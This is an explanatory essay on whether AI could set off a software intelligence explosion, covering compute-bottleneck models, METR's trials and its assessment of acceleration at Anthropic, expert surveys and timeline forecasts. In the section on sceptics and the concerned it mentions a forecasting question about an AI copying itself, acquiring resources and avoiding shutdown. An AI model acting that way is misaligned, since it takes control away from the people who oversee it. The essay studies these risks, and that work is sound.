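They also doubt that the equation would hold during an intelligence explosion, which could multiply the number of researchers by thousands within a few years. Economists designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year.

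Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that many of the fiercest debates about AI, including whether automated research would greatly speed up progress, depend on what "software progress" consists of. Patel and Han's comparison of datasets and model designs suggests that some of what researchers count as better algorithms may be better training data. Ho and Whitfill think this would make a software intelligence explosion less likely. They think one would still be possible, because AI could also filter data, check it and write new problems.

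Some of the progress may also have depended on growth in computing. Each time companies got many more chips, researchers could look for methods that only work at the new scale, and nobody had yet found the easiest ones. Eth and Davidson accept that with a fixed number of chips, researchers would have no new scales to explore, so returns might diminish much more steeply than they have so far.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate these explanations:

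- Train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and old and new data, to find out how much each contributes.
- Give researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes, and compare how much they improve the software.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Assigning computing budgets at random would be the most direct test of whether computing produces good ideas. A company that finds good ideas chooses how much computing to give them, so it's hard to tell from the historical record whether the computing produced the ideas. But an experiment at the scale of the largest models costs as much as training one, so only a few companies could run it.

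### The compute bottleneck

Even a high r may not be enough if research needs experiments as well as thinking. Economists usually describe such a process with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that one input can replace the other equally easily whatever the mix. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, applies it to AI research:

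Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking, and α is the weight on computing. The substitution parameter, ρ (rho), measures how easily thinking can replace computing. If ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can increase Y.

Set K and L to 1 today, let α be one half, and let ρ be −0.2. If computing stays fixed, the formula becomes:

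Y = [0.5 + 0.5L<sup>−0.2</sup>]<sup>−5</sup>

As L grows, L<sup>−0.2</sup> shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, which is 32, and can't exceed it however many AI researchers are added. Ten times as much thinking makes progress 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it about 10 times as fast, and a billion times as much makes it about 30 times as fast.

The cap changes enormously with small changes in ρ:

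| ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No cap |

Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch has cited a study of US manufacturing whose estimate corresponds to −0.4, and argued that a value like that would stop a software intelligence explosion early. Since ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow near the cap.

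The cap also depends on α, which Davidson sets to one half throughout. If α were two-thirds, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of computing's share of research spending, a ρ of −0.2 would cap progress at less than 8 times its present speed.

If ρ is exactly 0, the cap disappears, but fixed computing still makes it harder for progress to speed up. If computing has two-thirds of the weight and stays fixed, only the remaining third of research effort grows with the number of AI researchers, so r has to be above 3 rather than 1 for progress to speed up. Multiplied by a third, Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1. Davidson thinks returns would still be comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ were 0. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much to raise the measured r for new abilities and other gains that the efficiency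 data miss.

### Two opposite estimates for AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of this kind of substitution in AI research itself. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution from how companies respond to prices. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers and a company then uses 20% more of it per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. Above 1, thinking can make up for a shortage of computing without limit. Below 1, there is a limit, and an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But if that were true, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

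When Whitfill and Wu measured computing directly, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing. When they instead counted experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

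The results differ because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and a company uses 100 times as much computing per researcher. The elasticity is then 2, a strong response to the lower price. But suppose the company's largest training runs have also grown a thousandfold. An experiment at the largest scale now costs 100 times as much as one did before, and the company can run only a tenth as many per researcher. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is 0.5. The same purchases therefore suggest no bottleneck if research needs computing in general, but a severe one if it needs experiments near the largest scale.

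The data don't show which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong. The estimate based on computing is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

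### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research than in manufacturing. The economic studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, usually over a short period. He calls it "heroic" to apply their results to a millionfold increase in thinking. Over longer periods, businesses find new ways to work with the inputs they have, and estimates of ρ move closer to 0. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

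The studies also cover only the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of making them smarter, which is an important part of the argument. Davidson mentions a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times, though this is only a guess from a few people.

Davidson's best argument is that better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the largest scale matter. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments each year, yet software progress did not slow down over the decade. This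 is evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, though it would be weaker if most of the useful progress came from a few companies that kept buying enough chips for large experiments.

Companies may also learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would let an explosion start and might slow it only after a few factors of ten. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) in under a year without more chips.

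He gets this range for ρ partly by rejecting values that imply too low a cap on how much unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress. He finds a cap at or below tenfold implausible, and one at or below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. Someone who finds such low caps plausible would not have this reason to reject those values.

The sceptics' position has a similar weakness, because they haven't shown that a shortage of computing is holding AI research back now. They infer the strength of the bottleneck from data on factories, or from an assumption about which experiments matter. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's investigation of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even if the finding is right, a bottleneck could appear later, because at a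 ρ of −0.2 the formula gives a large speed-up before progress nears the cap.

### Sceptical estimates from 2026

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually but doubts it will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

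Part of Naam's evidence in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* is how little extra research OpenAI seems to get from extra AI. He reports that, per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, doubling the tokens brings about 7% more experiments.

Treating tokens as research effort and experiments as progress is one way to get a shortfall of the size he describes. λ is then about 0.1. If β is between 0.5 and 1, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, which is five to ten times too low.

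But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. It depends on how many chips a company has, so it might barely rise even if AI made each experiment much more informative. Researchers also use cheap tokens for tasks that matter less. The comparison is therefore better evidence that token use overstates AI's contribution than that the contribution is small. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that the loop is below the threshold, but by a much smaller factor of about 1.7. Naam calls his calibration tentative and wants to update it as data come in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since reported rising success on longer research tasks.

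Naam also objects to what other models assume about adding researchers. In Eth and Davidson's simplest example, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assumed that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. Usually, λ is below 1.

In the experiments Naam reviews, large teams of AI agents solved problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems rose only with the logarithm of their number, or more slowly. If research worked that way, going from a thousand agents to a million would only double its speed, since the logarithm to base 10 would go from 3 to 6. If the extra agents came from software becoming a thousand times as efficient, and β were 0.5, further improvements would be about 32 times harder to make, so progress would be far slower than at the start.

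This is a serious objection to models in which only the number of AI researchers grows, but it is less convincing when each researcher also gets better. Most of these experiments measure how well many agents solve one problem together, whereas separate teams in a research programme can work on different problems. Naam agrees that output can rise in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent.

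The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending instead. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because β could still be smaller than λ.

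Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent gains in AI capabilities. If he is right, software was improving quickly even as research costs rose, and estimates of r based on slower software progress are too low. For example, if efficiency had grown sixfold a year instead of threefold, Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI would give an r of about 1.6 instead of 0.96.

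However, Kaplan's statement is about what made the models better, not what researchers needed to discover the improvements. Finding an algorithm that greatly reduces the computing needed to train a model can still take thousands of experiments. If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort and the number of chips is fixed, an r of 1.6 falls to about 0.5.

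## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Estimates of r come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. Since 2025, METR and the AI companies have also tried to measure what AI contributes. Their data mainly test the first of the four claims behind rapid takeoff, that AI helps with AI research. The data also provide evidence on the third claim, that progress speeds up, but only for the period when people still do much of the work. They give some idea of how far AI is from doing all the research, but almost no evidence about how long a speed-up would last.

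Some measurements track uplift, which is how much more productive AI makes a worker or team. Others track acceleration, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by an earlier pace. Uplift can be large while acceleration is small, because a researcher who writes programs twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run them on.

### Two trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

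Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects developers' speed now. The finding about self-reports is less dated. The developers had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by roughly half.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both figures unreliable.

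The trial had a selection problem. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Suppose a developer has five tasks like that and five ten-hour tasks on which AI saves no time. AI would cut his total from 150 hours to 60, but if he submitted only the ten-hour tasks, the trial would show no saving.

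METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. One participant didn't complete any of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once and did something else while they waited, so they could hardly say how long a given task had taken. METR thinks the results probably understate the true effect, but can't tell by how much. Finding a comparison group that will work without AI gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

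### Eight times the code

Without a usable trial, researchers have turned to records of output. The eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic is the most quoted figure, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much extra research that much code would represent. The estimate was his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

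Kwa treats research as the product of two inputs, code and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing. If coding took up a share β of working time before AI (a different β from the one in the growth equation), and the amount of code rises by a factor M while everything else stays the same, then:

uplift = M<sup>β</sup>

With M at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8.

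This formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Kwa tried a range of others, and the answer stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster for output to rise eightfold. A much smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers will then spend nearly all their time on it. The change in time spent coding and the change in the required speed-up happen to cancel almost exactly when M is close to 7.4.

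The answer depends much more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding and on how much of the extra code is padding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows either number. Kwa set the share of time at half because most people he asked found that reasonable. As for padding, developers in METR's first trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the middle of that range, useful code has risen only about 4.4-fold.

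| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if useful code rose 8-fold | Uplift if it rose 4.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 4.8 | 3.0 |

Anthropic's staff may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa says people at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. But his calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. He settles on an uplift of about 2.5.

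To convert uplift into acceleration, he uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research rises with researchers' productivity to the power 0.55, and computing gets the remaining weight. An uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. This explains how Anthropic could report in April 2026 that AI had come well short of doubling its pace of progress, even if its researchers were getting more than twice as much done.

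### What the staff believe

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In a March 2026 survey, their median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would value having its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without tiring. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model estimated a factor of about 12 on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier.

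These figures came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had also objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing.

The error in the 2025 trial gives some idea of how far off people's estimates of their own speedup can be, but it can't be used to correct other estimates. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by half, as the developers in the trial did, their real uplift would still be about 8, and by Greenblatt's rule research would be running about three times as fast as it would without AI. METR's central estimate of the company's acceleration is only about two, though METR would not be surprised by three. If two is right, the staff's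 estimates are further off than the developers' were, or a productive employee adds less to the company's progress than the rule implies, or both.

### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from a study in which METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen people and saw records of training runs, computing, headcount, code and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

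The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The index jointly estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for an acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

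On METR's chart, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reads the recent trend on that chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. Anthropic has therefore been making roughly two years' progress per year, measured at the earlier rate. Anthropic had earlier calculated a ratio of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

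The result is sensitive to choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. One is that rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. The other is that the index understated Anthropic's early models, which would make the later climb look too steep. If Anthropic had really been gaining 19 points a year before October 2025 instead of 15, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

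The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. But the index can also miss progress. In August, Anthropic put an internal system called Model 2 just 1.5 points ahead of its predecessor on the index, while Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points to a big jump on a test of whether the model could substitute for the company's researchers.

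### Why it wasn't computing power

Anthropic has been training its models with more and more computing power, so their scores would have risen anyway. But this could explain a steeper rise only if compute had started growing faster. If training compute triples every year and each tripling adds 8 points, scores rise by a steady 8 points a year. For compute to add 16 points a year, it would have to grow ninefold annually. METR saw the figures for training compute and is confident that nothing like this happened.

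Research might also go faster for other reasons, such as more staff, more chips for experiments, or a good idea. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this guess is substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

By Greenblatt's rule, an acceleration of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 2.7, close to the 2.5 to 2.8 that Kwa estimated from lines of code. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different data, but it is loose. The same calculation gives an uplift of 1.5 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 5.7 if it is 3.

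METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, ideas, or chips for training and experiments. It found no clear bottleneck, but its view changed several times as new information came in, and it isn't confident in its final view.

### Rival explanations

After METR published its report, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's scores on the public index may have begun rising faster simply because the company got the benefit of reasoning later than OpenAI did. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, the slope of its scores roughly doubled. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. That change was about the same size and also looks like a switch from one straight line to another. Nobody credited AI agents with the change at OpenAI, because in 2024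 agents weren't good enough to help much.

If AI agents were now doubling the pace of research, one might expect OpenAI, which has good agents of its own, to have sped up a second time. But nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company and no sign of the fourfold rise that two doublings would produce.

METR's account is partly compatible with this, since METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the change of late 2025. But METR also thinks AI's share has grown since. If a single straight line fits the whole period since October 2025, the effect of the other causes must have faded at about the same rate as AI's help increased. This could have happened, because the gains from a new training method do run out. But it is a more complicated explanation than either one alone, and the evidence that might support it isn't public.

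A second possibility is that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it moved to Mythos, a larger family of models. If scores rise by 15 points a year and one new model adds an extra 10, that year's gain is 25 points, which looks like an acceleration of about 1.7 times. The unreleased models' scores kept climbing quickly after the jump, which is evidence against the jump being the whole explanation. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. If so, the acceleration is real but smaller than METR's central figure.

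### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

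So the public has little beyond METR's judgement on the central questions of cause and bottlenecks. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Even people who saw the redacted evidence found it ambiguous, and METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret it.

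Still, the study corrected a public claim that outsiders couldn't have corrected alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

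### How much AI does alone

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The companies' own figures are consistent with this. In OpenAI's data on research tasks, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. It would complete a two-hour sequence of eight such tasks only about 17% of the time, assuming that each task succeeds or fails independently and nobody corrects mistakes. With a person there to catch each mistake, the same AI could save most of those two hours, so uplift can be large long before AI can work alone.

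Anthropic's chart of its AI development work shows no tasks that Claude does fully autonomously. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a figure from one of the company's critics that Claude "leads" 26% of the tasks. Leading a task with a person in charge is more than assisting, but it isn't enough for Good's argument.

METR's finding that progress was running at double speed is compatible with Naam's argument, based on OpenAI's data, that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If AI helps a great deal, a company could double its pace once and then stay at that pace, even if its loop is too weak to sustain itself.

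### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether overall AI progress had accelerated since 2023. It fitted several kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI ability, then compared how well the curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Judging a curve only by how well it fits past data is a common mistake, because a flexible curve can fit that data closely and still predict badly.

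Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. They were Epoch's index, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can do (on a logarithmic scale), and an index of mathematical ability. One of the other curves tested was a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards infinity, as the simplest models of an intelligence explosion predict. Across the three measures, the hyperbola fit the data less well than a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

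Epoch and METR agree that progress has sped up by a factor of about two, but they differ on when and why. Epoch found that the change began with reasoning models, when AI did little AI research, which shows that progress can double in pace without a feedback loop. This makes nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's rise more believable. But Epoch ran its test before Anthropic had trained the newest models in METR's study, and its data cover the whole field, where a change at a single company would be hard to see. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review from the same spring, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much.

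The hyperbola's worse fit is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because in the growth equation, runaway and fading progress look almost the same for the first few doublings. If reasoning training explains Anthropic's rise, its scores should keep climbing by about 29 points a year. If AI caused the rise and each model speeds up work on the next, the yearly gain should itself grow. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, in part because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, but one year of scores from one company is too little data to tell whether the yearly gain is constant or growing.

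## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and dated forecasts

The measurements can't yet show whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-up, so many people ask experts what they expect. Experts can consider things that no equation includes, such as how research at their own company is going, but they disagree widely.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers several times since 2016 how likely the intelligence explosion argument is to be broadly correct. In the survey's version of the argument, AI does nearly all research and development, which speeds up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

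In the survey of late 2023, 29% of respondents called it likely or quite likely, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2016 the figures were 29%, 21% and 50%. Opinion hardly changed between the two surveys, even though ChatGPT was released in that time. That may be reasonable, because respondents were asked what would happen if AI did nearly all research, not whether it soon will. It may also mean that few of them had thought much about the question.

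The 2023 survey's 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or journals, but they were only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted. The argument they were asked about also requires all technology to advance ten times as fast. AI could go far beyond human ability in two years without that, so a researcher could reject the argument and still expect a rapid takeoff. The 2022 survey asked about takeoff more directly. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of becoming able to do every task better than people, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

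Small changes in a question's wording have large effects on the answers. In 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, cites such effects as a sign that most experts haven't thought hard about these forecasts.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the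 researchers at leading AI companies.

Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results that academics don't. They may also have joined these companies because they already expected rapid progress, and they have a financial interest in it. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use, which would leave outside experts with even less evidence.

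The sample can't show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) took part. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. These methods tend to miss people who don't take the subject seriously, because they rarely write papers about it or recommend one another for interviews.

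### A tournament and its results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity's survival. The 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%, a gap that narrowed little over months of argument.

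The institute has since scored the questions whose answers are known. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 10% chance and the experts had given them 25%. For the Olympiad question, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

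Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the same general progress raised the scores on all four questions, so they aren't independent tests. Across all subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well on the short-term questions didn't have noticeably different views about long-term risk from the others. So a good short-term record gives little help in choosing between the long-term forecasts.

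### Sceptics and the concerned

The institute then brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't, and had them spend eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The sceptics and the concerned were much closer about the next thousand years, giving about a 30% and a 40% chance respectively that AI would cause some very bad outcome for humanity. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to adapt, while the concerned thought AI could become far more capable than people within decades. The most useful question for narrowing the gap was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources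 and avoid being shut down, though even a clear answer would have left most of the gap in place.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, then looked for those on which opposing speakers disagreed. On existential risk, the speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts or values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but this suggests that more facts about today's AI won't settle the argument unless they also bear on how AI will develop.

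The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys more than 300 experts. In results published in November 2025, the experts gave on average a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which it outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An AI solved one within a year, so their other forecasts may also be too slow.

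### From assumptions to dates

A few forecasters publish specific dates. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. For each stage, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then shortened that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work.

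Suppose people working without AI would take four years to get from one milestone to the next, and AI makes research five times as fast at the start of that stage and 25 times as fast at the end. If the speed rises by a steady percentage as the work advances, the stage takes just under five months. If the speedup is half as large throughout, the stage takes nearly ten months.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced these calculations in December 2025, has three stages. The first extends the trend in METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can do until it reaches an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the second, AI gets better at choosing experiments (research taste) until it matches the best human researcher. The team calls the result a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves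 itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The AI Futures Project runs the model many times with different inputs, some from data and the rest what it calls "intuitive guesses".

One of the guesses is about the shape of the curve, and Kokotajlo prefers one in which each doubling of task length comes sooner than the last. If doublings take equal time instead and his other inputs stay the same, the automated coder arrives five years later. The blogger titotal had criticised the use of accelerating curves in the *AI 2027* model. Choosing such a curve can determine most of the forecast, because if the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, task length becomes infinite after 45 months, whether AI can now do one-second or one-hour tasks.

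In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project compares timelines models to war games, which armies use even though nobody can predict a war precisely. It recommends plans that would work if AI arrived soon and wouldn't backfire if it didn't. Planning is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't make the model's dates more reliable.

By August 2026 the team had a simpler method, described by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It assumes that the extra speed AI gives programmers, which is the uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive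 in May 2028.

The same calculation gives September 2027 if current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported, and spring 2030 if it is 1.04, the lower figure from METR's second trial with developers. The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and the dates based on revenue, uplift and task length were similar. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though the same three people chose the inputs for all three extrapolations.

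### Revisions in both directions

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors already expected events to move more slowly than in the story. One of them wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, and that the scenario was roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. In the comparison that gave a five-year delay, the team attributed about two years to a smaller effect from early automation, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power needed for experiments added about another. New estimates for other inputs, some based on new data, accounted for the remaining year.

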